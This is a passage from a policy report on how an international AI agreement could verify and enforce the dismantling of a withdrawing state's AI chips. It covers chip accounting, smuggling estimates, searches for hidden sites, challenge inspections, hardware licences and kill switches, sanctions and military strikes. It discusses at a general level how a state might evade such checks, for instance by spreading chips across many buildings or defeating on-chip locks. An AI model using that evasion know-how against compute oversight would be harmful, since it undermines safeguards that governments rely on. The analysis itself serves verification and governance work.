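| Interviews and whistleblowers | Staff know of a swap or false record | Usable almost at once | Loyal or frightened staff may stay silent |

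In an on-chip location check, a server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. A reply within two milliseconds means the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away, because the signals cannot travel faster than light. However, Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted the key could make another device answer from the expected place. The method also cannot confirm destruction, because a chip that has stopped answering may be intact and in storage.

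The main technical studies broadly agree about which verification methods are ready. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start physical inspections immediately but that most of the methods they survey need years of research. *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states could not verify rules on data-centre calculations today, but could after five years of serious effort. Its forecast is for a demanding verification task, because it assumes that developers can train models across many small sites and that even secret military uses may need monitoring.

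*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led by Baker, draws on a literature review and 18 expert interviews. It concludes that states could eventually have six largely independent ways to check large-scale computing. Three rely on staff or intelligence agencies and would need little preparation. The other three use chip security features, network taps, or sensors that measure, for example, power use. A state could probably evade these three until engineers had solved many remaining problems, and the paper gives no date for completing that work.

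Chips that already had security features would make the work easier, but replacing today's chips would add time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of four years to bring new secure chips into use. They think engineers could refit existing chips in one or two years if governments were already tracking them. That would come after the years needed to develop the security features.

Progress since these studies has been modest. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location from the delay in its replies. MIRI's *Summary*, published in 2026, still says current chips cannot protect their keys from a well-resourced attacker. The memory-wiping trial on Nvidia's H200 chips also tested a working prototype, but it deals with hidden data rather than missing hardware. No government appears to have announced a trial in which foreign inspectors followed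 AI chips from a data centre to a shredder.

Such a trial would not require a treaty, because companies already scrap worn-out chips. Two governments could invite each other's inspectors to track a few thousand of these chips, record every failed seal and wrong serial number, and use the results to write the missing annex. Baker found that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, and that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would also oversee the destruction of ordinary broken chips from the start, so they could practice for years before any state gave notice.

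## Looking for hardware that was never declared

Inspectors can check whether a state's register of chips is complete by comparing the number of chips the country should have with the number they can account for, or by searching for hidden sites. Intelligence agencies would probably find a secret data centre with 10,000 H100s but might never find one with a hundred. Today's best counts of the world's chips are also far too rough to show that a hundred are missing.

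### Balancing the books

The count is a subtraction:

**missing chips = made + imported − exported − scrapped − still on the register**

The IAEA draws up a similar balance for nuclear material and calls the remainder "material unaccounted for". Chips should be easier to count than plutonium because each chip is a separate object with a serial number, whereas plutonium sticks to pipes and has to be measured. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would track new chips from the factory to installation in a declared cluster. If that worked perfectly, the balance for new chips would be exact.

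The hardest chips to find are those that companies sold before tracking began. Scher and colleagues propose tracing these through the sales records of chip designers, server makers and distributors, with foreign inspectors checking samples of the records. Memory makers could provide an independent check on the number of chips, because each H100 has five working stacks of fast memory, which very few companies make. The records will be poorest for chips that changed owners several times, or that failed and were thrown away before anyone had to report it.

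Small errors in each figure add up, as these invented numbers for one country show:

| Item | Best estimate | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Made or imported | 1,200,000 | ± 24,000 |
| Exported again | 100,000 | ± 5,000 |
| Scrapped before the register began | 100,000 | ± 20,000 |
| Chips the country should have | 1,000,000 | ± 32,000 |
| Chips on the register | 990,000 | None |
| Missing | 10,000 | ± 32,000 |

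If the three errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares. That is still three times the gap of 10,000 chips. The missing chips could be in a secret data centre or reflect a bookkeeping mistake, and the true number could be anywhere from zero to 40,000. If all three errors ran in the same direction, the total would be out by 49,000. A cheating government would try to push them that way, for instance by exaggerating how many chips it had scrapped.

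Errors also build up. If a country installs 300,000 chips a year and half a per cent of them go missing, the loss is only 1,500 a year, but more than 10,000 after seven years. Inspectors should therefore reconcile the accounts every time a state updates its register, and investigate each gap while the people involved still remember what happened.

### The world's chips and the smuggled ones

Nobody has a complete list of the AI chips that exist. The best public count, from Epoch AI, put the world total above 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Figures Epoch AI published in April imply that the total had reached about 20 million by the end of 2025, after tripling during that year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold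 a year. If that continued, the total would reach roughly 50 million by the end of 2026. About 72 per cent of the computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

These totals rely heavily on inference. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that Nvidia does not consistently report how many of each chip it sells, so researchers have to divide its revenue between chip types. The count covers five large chip designers but not smaller ones. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the researchers had not subtracted all of Oracle's chips from the total for "other" owners, which inflated the world total by around a million H100-equivalents. They found and corrected the mistake themselves, but it was a hundred times larger than the gap in the example above. Treaty inspectors with access to company accounts should produce much more accurate totals.

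Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods:

- The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. It then adjusts for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody has detected. This gives about 530,000.
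- The second multiplies the estimated number of sellers in China by how much each sells, then adds chips that buyers obtained without going through a dealer. This gives about 700,000.

The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI's central guess is 25 per cent, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit trade, traced diverted chips through six months of government records and warned that its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume.

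Comparing two records of the same hardware can reveal diversion even when neither record is reliable. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with smuggling, though customs services also classify goods differently. Press reports said that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That would leave about 50,000 chips unaccounted for, but nobody has proved that they went to China.

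An AI agreement would have to bring these chips onto the register. If China left out even 290,000 of them, they could together complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in four days. But their owners have good reason not to declare them, because doing so would reveal the suppliers and invite American penalties. The United States could offer an amnesty for chips that owners declare by the deadline, forgiving past breaches of its export controls in return for a much more accurate starting count.

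### What a 1 per cent gap allows

Suppose a departing state should have one million H100-equivalents and inspectors can account for 99 per cent of them. If the other 10,000 ran at half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours and 10^26 FLOP in about 117 days, according to the breakout formula used earlier for leftover chips.

A count that is 99 per cent complete therefore gives almost no protection against a run at the MIRI limit, and less than four months' protection against a run a hundred times larger. The next table shows how many of the million chips could be missing for each length of delay that the other parties might want.

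| Minimum delay | Chips that may be missing if 10^24 FLOP is dangerous | Chips that may be missing if 10^26 FLOP is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 390 (0.04%) | 39,000 (3.9%) |
| One year | 32 (0.003%) | 3,200 (0.3%) |
| Two years | 16 (0.0016%) | 1,600 (0.16%) |

No national count is likely to be accurate to 32 chips in a million. Accuracy to 3,200 in a million, or about 0.3 per cent, is demanding but conceivable if inspectors have tracked serial numbers for years. As with leftover chips, the allowance should be a fixed number rather than a percentage. If the United States had about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, as the figures above suggest, 3,200 would be only 0.02 per cent of them.

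Some of the missing chips may be broken, or scattered among owners who do not know they should have reported them, so a shortfall in the records does not prove that a hidden data centre exists. To use 10,000 of the missing chips for training, a government would have to gather them or link several sites, and find about 14 megawatts of power. That would give other governments a second chance to detect the chips.

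### Ways to find a hidden site

Scher and colleagues think that finding a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents is easy and that finding one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They also rate how useful each method would be to foreign governments at different sizes:

| Method | Smallest site where they rate it very useful | Main limit |
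|---|---|---|
| Satellites and aircraft | 10,000, with some help at 1,000 | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
| Electricity use | 10,000 | Other industries use as much power |
| Supply-chain records | 16 | Smuggled chips have false or missing records |
| Interviews | None, but some help down to 16 | People can lie |
| Whistleblowers | 16 | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Inspections of suspected sites | 100, with some help at 16 | Inspectors must know where to look |

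The draft's ratings are judgements that no government has tested by hiding chips and having another government look for them. The figure for supply-chain records looks optimistic for chips already sold, because so little is known about smuggling, but it is more believable for chips that inspectors track from the factory.

Large sites are visible from above because they need big buildings, electrical substations and cooling equipment that gives off a lot of heat. A government could bury the power lines, but the digging would take a long time and show up in satellite images. A better hiding place would be an aluminium smelter or desalination plant that already had a large power supply. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could visit every smelter to check that nobody has converted it. These visits would not find a separate site of 1,000 chips, which needs about 1.4 megawatts, no more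 than many ordinary factories use. Ten such sites would hold the 10,000 chips in the example.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats satellite images only as a supplement and relies more on people. Building a data centre takes electricians, cooling engineers, equipment suppliers, security guards and AI researchers. Investigators can interview them separately and look for contradictions. The paper calls interviews simple and well established, but says it is unclear how effective they are because that depends on how well the participants lie. Intelligence agencies can also recruit informants or intercept messages without the suspected state's consent, though they may be unable to share their evidence.

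Whistleblowers could report a site of any size. Article X of the MIRI draft would protect employees, contractors, officials and suppliers who disclose a violation in good faith, and their relatives who are at risk. Secrecy agreements would not bind them, and parties would have to offer them asylum and safe passage out of the country. Nuclear treaties have no equivalent protection. The draft does not promise informants money, because other governments might object to paying citizens to betray their own country.

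The more people know about a hidden site, the more likely it is that one of them will report it. If each person independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting the site in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 63 per cent with 100 people and about 10 per cent with ten. The true figures might be much lower, because a government would choose its staff for loyalty and could threaten their families. Offering asylum to relatives as well as to the informant weakens that threat, provided they can reach the border.

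Finding the smaller sites would also take time. Under the timetable attached to the MIRI draft, authorities would be monitoring all clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. Clusters between 16 and 100 would take until the second year, which conflicts with the 120-day deadline in Article V. A state that gave notice soon after joining could therefore complete its twelve months' notice and leave before anyone had finished looking for its small clusters.

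### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection lets foreign officials enter a suspected site at short notice. Under the MIRI draft, any party may request one based on credible information, but the Executive Council must approve it by consensus. The host country must then open the site within 24 hours. Until it does, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The host and the requesting party must both approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit.

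The United States and China could therefore each veto an inspection of their own territory or an ally's. The procedure would work against a country that neither wanted to protect, but not when one suspected the other, which is the case that matters most to both. If the United States suspected a secret Chinese data centre, it could study satellite images, recruit informants and obtain all the technical body's information, but it would have no right to send inspectors to the site.

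The draft is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the voting rule. Under the convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it within twelve hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. An AI agreement could adopt the same rule, but with only two council members, nobody would be left to vote. The simplest solution would be to let the United States and China each demand a fixed number of inspections per year in the other's territory without the Council's approval. The limit would keep either country from using inspections to harass the other.

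A right of entry can also go unused. No state appears to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1997, even when governments publicly accused others of cheating. An accuser risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and may have to reveal how it learned of the site. AI inspections would need to be routine enough that requesting one did not amount to a public accusation.

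The 24-hour delay matters less for a large site than for a small one. At the rate used earlier for clearing data centres, eight crews could remove 1,000 H100s from the racks in about a day, though they would still have to get the chips past the guards. Fifty crews would need more than a day and a half to clear a site with 10,000. But a Council member would learn of the request before the 24 hours began, and could start moving its chips while the Council was still debating.

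The limit of 20 would also favour a state that spread its chips out. If it divided 10,000 chips among a hundred buildings, inspectors would need five years to visit them all, even if an informant had supplied every address. The limit should not apply to a state that has given notice of withdrawal, because the other parties have only a year to complete their search.

### How inspectors checked South Africa

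South Africa is the best evidence that inspectors can reconstruct a dismantlement they did not see. It had built six nuclear bombs by the end of the 1980s. President F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled in 1990, and engineers had almost finished when the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. De Klerk did not reveal that the bombs had existed until March 1993, after the dismantling was complete.

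South Africa had kept the highly enriched uranium from its bombs, so the IAEA's inspectors could measure it. They compared the amount with the enrichment plant's operating records, which showed how much the plant could have produced. The figures did not match at first, so the inspectors went through years of daily records and questioned the plant's staff until they were satisfied that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have made. They also studied the records of how engineers had dismantled each bomb.

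In September 1993 the agency reported that it had found no sign that the declared inventory was incomplete or that any part of the weapons programme survived. It did not claim to have proved that the inventory was complete and the programme gone. It did not formally conclude until 2010 that all the nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use.

South Africa had several advantages that a state leaving an AI agreement might lack. Its government wanted the inspectors to succeed and let them visit almost anywhere they asked. The programme was small, and one plant had produced the bomb material. Above all, the government was joining a treaty and hoped to end its isolation, whereas a state leaving an agreement has less to gain from being believed.

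The South African case does show which evidence an AI agreement should preserve. Companies should keep purchase records, electricity bills and maintenance logs from before and during the agreement, so that inspectors can estimate how many chips a site once held. States should also keep the fragments of destroyed chips until the final certificate is issued. If the fragments went to a landfill, inspectors would have only the paperwork, whereas in South Africa the uranium confirmed the records.

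### Why doubts about Iraq persisted

Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons but still failed to convince its accusers. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and its nuclear programme. The IAEA supervised the nuclear work, and a new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) supervised the rest. Iraq gave the inspectors incomplete declarations and secretly destroyed many weapons.

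UNSCOM's inspectors eventually accounted for 817 of the 819 Scud missiles that Iraq had imported from the Soviet Union, by comparing records and digging up the wreckage of missiles that Iraq had blown up. They also discovered that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. Iraq could not explain where much of the material had gone, and in July 1995 it admitted that it had produced biological weapons agents.

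The next month Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. The Iraqi government feared what he would reveal and handed over a large store of hidden documents. Kamel told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its weapons, but his statement could not settle the matter, because an informant can more easily lead inspectors to a hidden site than prove that none exists. He returned to Iraq in 1996 after promises of a pardon, and gunmen killed him within days.

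Inspectors never resolved some other discrepancies. One Iraqi air force document suggested that the country had dropped about 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran than it had declared. The difference might have been a hidden stockpile or a wartime error. Iraq also kept obstructing inspectors, who withdrew in December 1998 shortly before the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days. American newspapers then reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to spy on Saddam Hussein's security services, and these reports supported one of Iraq's main complaints.

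No UN weapons inspectors searched Iraq for almost four years after the bombing. They returned in November 2002 and had found no stockpiles when the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991, and they thought Saddam Hussein had left some doubt about his weapons partly to deter Iran.

Accounting for AI chips could be much harder than accounting for Iraq's missiles. After years of intrusive work, UNSCOM could not account for two of 819 missiles, or about 0.24 per cent. The same share of one million H100s would be about 2,400 chips, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in five days. But governments that assume the worst about every unexplained gap may attack a country that has already disarmed, as happened with Iraq, and a country that expects to be attacked anyway has little reason to disarm.

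An AI agreement should specify in advance how to respond when chips are unaccounted for. Missing chips could justify more inspections, but the use of force should require separate evidence that someone is using them, such as an unexplained power supply or a reliable informant's report.

### Inspection after a state has left

The MIRI draft gives inspectors no clear right to enter a state once its withdrawal takes effect. The Executive Council may ask a non-party for information, and the access rules refer to "the nation in which the site is present", but neither provision would bind a state that has left unless the agreement had a survival clause. The promises not to hide sites from satellites and not to punish whistleblowers would also lapse.

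*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten ways of detecting violations by what they require. Some need little or no access to the suspected country, others need its approval, and a third group depends on rules about the chips themselves. Only the first group would reliably remain available after a hostile exit from the agreement. Governments could still watch power lines from space, follow chip shipments and offer asylum to defectors. *Verification for International AI Governance* says such one-sided methods are useful for seeing broadly what a state is building, including its investments in computing and power, but of limited use for learning what its computers are calculating.

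This would probably be enough to reveal a new site of 10,000 H100s or more, although perhaps not before it had finished a run of 10^24 FLOP. A few hundred chips left over from before the withdrawal could stay hidden for years. The other parties would also find it harder to correct mistakes, because a false alarm that inspectors could once have cleared up with a day's work inside the building would remain a suspicion.

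If a survival clause keeps the right of entry in force, it should do so for several years, because chips hidden during the notice period would still work long afterwards. Even then, inspectors may be unable to use the right. UNSCOM's authority in Iraq came from a Security Council resolution and did not depend on Iraq's membership of any treaty, but its inspectors could not work when Iraq refused to cooperate. The right would be more useful against a state that withdrew because of economic costs and wanted to keep trading with the other parties.

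Most of the search should therefore happen before the exit. Inspectors should reconcile the hardware records in the first weeks of the notice period, while company staff are still available for interviews, and use the remaining months to follow up gaps. Their final certificate should state the smallest hidden cluster they are confident they would have found. Evidence could support a claim such as "no undeclared site above 5,000 H100-equivalents". Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would have to certify that the state will be "unable" to build dangerous AI, which no search could establish.

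## Enforcing the duty against a state that has left

If a state leaves an AI agreement and keeps its data centres, the other parties can use controls they installed beforehand or apply pressure afterwards. Controls built into the chips could take effect within days, but nobody has built them for this purpose. Governments can already impose sanctions or launch military strikes, but sanctions work slowly, and strikes on a nuclear-armed country could start a catastrophic war.

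### How fast enforcement has to be

Enforcement succeeds only if it stops the state before it finishes a prohibited system:

**detection time + response time < breakout time**

Detection time runs from the start of the attempt until other governments are sure enough to act. Response time runs from then until the chips stop running, which may be long after anyone announces sanctions.

Suppose a state keeps 10,000 H100s, other governments need a month to confirm a banned training run, and sanctions take another year to make the state stop. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take 28 hours and one of 10^26 FLOP about four months, so the state would finish either before the thirteen months were up. With only 1,000 H100s, the 10^26 FLOP run would take 3.2 years, and the sanctions would have time to work.

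A single run at the MIRI limit would not produce superintelligence, since companies had trained larger models by 2025. Nobody knows how much training superintelligence would need, so the breakout time could be much longer than these figures, or shorter if a saved model needed only a little more training.

The MIRI draft gives a party accused of a breach 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough that other parties will wait for a ruling before they act. But 100,000 H100s could reach 10^26 FLOP in twelve days, so waiting for the explanation alone could take up nearly half that time.

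### Shut-off devices and licences

Scher and colleagues suggest mutual kill switches that would let the United States and China each permanently shut down the other's chip clusters. The simplest version would be a device that destroys the hardware when it receives a signal. But the device would be on the territory of the state whose chips it could destroy, and that state's engineers could block the signal or remove the device. The other side would therefore be under pressure to use it at the first suspicion. A hacker or a false alarm could also destroy billions of dollars' worth of chips that nobody had misused.

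Licences reduce this pressure because the chips stop by default. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence as a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computation. Once the chip has used that amount, it stops or slows down until its owner obtains another licence.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design. It puts thousands of small circuits called security blocks into each chip, and each block controls some essential part of the chip's work. The blocks operate independently, in five steps:

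1. When the chip powers up, the block has no allowance and prevents its part of the chip from working.
2. The block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the licence issuer.
3. The issuer signs the number with a secret key and returns it as a licence.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and the block stops work again when it reaches zero.

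The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. The chip contains only a public key, which can check signatures but not create them, so taking the chip apart would not reveal the secret key. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of a chip like the H100.

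The length of a licence limits how much computing a state can do after the issuers stop renewing it. In one day, 10,000 H100s can perform about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the MIRI limit. A site with 100,000 would need a new licence every 2.8 hours to keep it from finishing a banned run on its last one. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that chips keep working when communications fail. If a state leaves with proper notice, the issuers can make its last licence end on the day it leaves, so long licences are most dangerous when a state repudiates the agreement without warning.

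Petrie leaves open who should issue the licences, but recommends requiring several independent parties to sign, so that one stolen key is not enough. The number of signatures also determines who could abuse the system:

| Signatures needed to renew | Who can stop the chips | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Both the United States and China | Either of them | Either could threaten a shutdown in an unrelated dispute, or they could leave together and keep signing |
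| Any three of five governments | Any three acting together | A departing state with two allies among the five could keep its chips running |
| All five governments | Any one of them | One government could demand concessions from the rest |

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls the power to disable one another's computing a "mutual veto". It predicts that states would rarely use the veto, but that those behind in AI could use the threat of it to make the leaders slow down or share their technology. That threat would also give a leading state a reason to refuse the system. The chips would also stop for good if somebody destroyed every copy of the keys. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, though each one needs guarding.

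None of this hardware is ready. Petrie's design is for future chips. An earlier proposal by Petrie and colleagues would use the security features of existing chips. It could be introduced faster but could fail at a single weak point. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that Nvidia's chips lack a dedicated hardware security module. One expert interviewed for that paper said it was "very difficult" to persuade hardware companies to give up performance for security. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips, but warns that early versions may have to compromise on security.

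A departing state would also be a harder opponent than the secret billion-dollar project without government backing that Petrie mainly has in mind. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, but a state that unlocked only a hundred H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in four months. A state that made its own chips could leave the blocks out or add a hidden way around them. Petrie would have inspectors check the final design and take apart a sample of finished chips. Even so, licences would do little until almost every chip in the country needed one, because an owner prepared to break the rules openly could switch to unrestricted chips.

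### Custody abroad and financial deposits

Keeping chips or chip-making machines in a third country gives control to the host government, which could refuse to return them or give in to the owner's threats. A powerful owner might also retake them by force. But if the owner uses the chips remotely, the host can cut the connection within minutes, probably the fastest response that today's equipment allows.

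The equipment has to be abroad before relations break down. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia in 2015, when it expected sanctions relief in return. In 2026, after two rounds of bombing, Iran's top security official repeated that it would not send its uranium abroad under any deal with the United States, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

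States could also pay a deposit when they join and lose it if they leave without dismantling their hardware. The MIRI draft has no such scheme. An international bank or a neutral government could hold the money and return it in stages as inspectors certified the dismantling.

The 1981 settlement of the Tehran hostage crisis is a partial precedent. It put $1 billion of Iran's unfrozen assets into an account for paying American claims, and Iran promised to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million. Iran stopped doing so in 1992, and eight years later a tribunal ruled that it had broken the agreement. A promise of later payments is therefore a weaker guarantee than money already in the account, so each state should pay its full AI deposit at the start.

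A million H100s would cost about $31 billion at 2025 prices. A deposit of that size might persuade a state leaving for economic reasons to give up its chips, but it probably wouldn't persuade a government that expected superintelligence to make it the dominant military power. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's foreign reserves, and Russia went on fighting in Ukraine. The freeze may also make governments fear losing a deposit over a dispute unrelated to AI.

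| Tool | Who holds control | How it could fail | How others could abuse it | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill switch | The rival power | The owner removes it first | Sabotage or blackmail | No |
| Licensed chips | Several governments | The owner breaks the lock or uses unlicensed chips | Refusing renewal in an unrelated dispute | No |
| Custody abroad | The host country | The host gives in, or the owner retakes the chips | The host seizes or uses the chips | Yes |
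| Deposit | A bank or neutral government | The state accepts the loss | Freezing the money for other reasons | Yes |

### Export bans and sanctions

If these controls are missing, the other parties can refuse to trade with the departing state. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" whose members would restrict exports of advanced chips to any state not found to comply with an international agency's safeguards. A state that left an AI agreement and expelled its inspectors would presumably fail that test. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling chips, chip factories and cloud computing could restrain countries outside the agreement, including any that never joined.

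Cloud companies could close a departing state's accounts within hours, but a ban on chip exports works much more slowly. It limits how many chips the state can add, but those it already has keep working for years. Smugglers can also evade the ban, and they are thought to have brought hundreds of thousands of chips into China despite American controls. An export ban is most useful after a state has dismantled its hardware, because it keeps the state from replacing it.

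Broader sanctions have a mixed record. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues judged that sanctions had at least partly succeeded in about a third of 204 cases. The political scientist Robert Pape had examined 40 claimed successes from an earlier edition and accepted only five. North Korea kept its nuclear weapons despite years of sanctions. Finke relies mainly on reputation to restrain great powers, but notes that reputation matters most while states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states without it. A government that expected superintelligence to make it self-sufficient would not fear losing trade or damaging its reputation.

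Whether the duty to dismantle survives withdrawal also affects which sanctions are lawful. A government may generally stop trading with another unless it has promised to trade. If the duty survives and the departing state breaks it, the injured states may also suspend some of their own promises to that state, such as trade commitments, as long as their response is peaceful and proportionate. They lose this justification if the duty ended when the state left.

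### Protective Actions in the MIRI draft

Article XII of the MIRI draft allows any party to take "Protective Actions" against a state or other actor if there is credible evidence that it is developing superintelligence or imminently intends to. These actions include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Under Article XV, a state remains subject to them after it withdraws.

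Force is a last resort and must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, a party must first try other measures, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker must publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions for stopping. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the banned work has ended, or once the state has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the hardware. The Executive Council reviews every action afterwards.

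The article does not clearly enforce the duty to dismantle, because a Protective Action requires evidence of activities "aimed at developing or deploying ASI" (artificial superintelligence). A state could leave the agreement, refuse to give up its data centres and use them only for ordinary services, which would break its exit duty without meeting that condition. The draft should therefore provide a separate, non-military penalty for refusing to dismantle, such as an automatic export ban and the loss of a deposit.

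### What the UN Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans states from threatening or using force against one another, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force to maintain peace, unless a permanent member vetoes it, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The MIRI draft relies on Article 51 and argues that superintelligence would be so dangerous, and could arrive so fast, that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions".

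Training an AI model is not an armed attack, but many lawyers accept that a state may strike first if an attack is about to happen. They often cite the American secretary of state Daniel Webster, who wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". He was responding to a British raid that destroyed the steamer *Caroline* in 1837. Supporters of Article XII could reply that it will be too late to act after someone builds superintelligence, so the final training run is the last opportunity. But nobody can yet tell which run that would be, and "credible evidence" of a plan is a much looser test than Webster's.

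The precedents are also unfavourable. In 1981 Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor and claimed self-defence, but the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. A UN panel concluded in 2004 that a state may act alone against an imminent attack, but should take a more distant danger to the Council. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the strikes on Iran in June 2025. These cases show that governments sometimes use force to stop weapons programmes, but they do not show that the law allows it.

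The parties to an AI agreement could try to solve the problem by consenting to strikes in advance. Under Article XII, they agree not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression or retaliate against it. But a state that has left will claim it has withdrawn its consent, and a state that never joined never gave any. The Charter also overrides other treaties, and the International Law Commission considered the Charter's ban on force a clear example of a rule that no treaty can set aside. Article XII could at most keep the remaining parties from punishing a strike, and would not make an unlawful strike legal.

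Threats carry a legal risk too. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes an agreement void if one side obtained it through an unlawful threat of force. A government that agreed to scrap its data centres under threat of bombing could later argue that the deal never bound it.

### The risk of pretext and escalation

A powerful state could accuse a rival of building superintelligence as a pretext for weakening the rival's economy or overthrowing its government. The MIRI draft forbids using Protective Actions to seize territory, change a regime or take resources. Parties must also limit harm to civilians and essential services, but only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". That qualification matters because a data centre might run hospital or banking systems alongside a banned project.

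Cyprus shows how far a state can stretch a treaty right to intervene. A 1960 treaty let Britain, Greece and Turkey act to restore the island's constitutional order. Turkey cited the treaty when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by Greece's military rulers, and Turkish troops are still in the north. The MIRI draft usefully improves on that treaty by banning permanent occupation, but someone would have to enforce the ban.

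The Executive Council is poorly placed to judge whether a strike was justified, since the United States or China could block any finding against its own strike. An alternative version of the article, If Anyone Builds It's *Article XII*, would also require the Council to report to a conference of all the parties, which would expose a weak justification to more governments. An independent panel with access to the evidence would be a better safeguard.

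Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft could have left the possibility of force unstated, as similar agreements often do. They state it because they think the threat deters cheating and because a written rule can limit the use of force. This argument is reasonable when applied to a weak state that might misjudge how others would react. But an open threat also encourages governments to bury their data centres and distrust inspectors who know the locations. A nuclear-armed state could strike back if attacked, and after leaving the agreement it would no longer be bound by the promise not to retaliate.

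### The Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran combined limits that would expire, equipment in storage and sanctions designed to return automatically. Before the deal, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, and American officials estimated that it could make enough material for one bomb in two to three months. The United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany offered relief from sanctions if Iran accepted limits that lengthened this breakout time to about a year.

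| Item | What Iran did by January 2016 | Length of the main limit | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | Kept 6,104 installed and stored about 13,000 at home under IAEA seal | Ten years | Brought some stored machines back and built thousands of more advanced ones |
| Enriched uranium | Shipped about 11 tonnes to Russia and kept at most 300 kg, enriched to 3.67 per cent | Fifteen years | Had about 440 kg enriched to 60 per cent by June 2025 |
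| Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain | Stopped enriching but kept 1,044 centrifuges there | Fifteen years | Restarted enrichment in 2019 |
| Arak reactor | Removed the core and filled it with concrete | No similar reactors for fifteen years | Had not started the reactor when Israel bombed it in 2025 |

Most of the centrifuges therefore stayed in the country. The reactor core was the most important item that Iran made permanently unusable. But in 2019 the head of its atomic energy organisation said that Iran had secretly bought spare tubes to replace the ones it filled with concrete.

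The Iran deal collapsed before most of its limits expired, though critics had complained that Iran could simply wait them out. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States and restored American sanctions, although IAEA inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within the main limits. Iran waited about a year, then began to exceed them in stages. It passed the 3.67 per cent enrichment limit in July 2019 and reached 60 per cent in April 2021. In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official said Iran could produce enough fissile material for one bomb in about twelve days. Supporters of the deal blame the American exit, while opponents say the deal left Iran with too much equipment and know-how. Either way, Iran recovered quickly because it had kept machines, factories and engineers at home.

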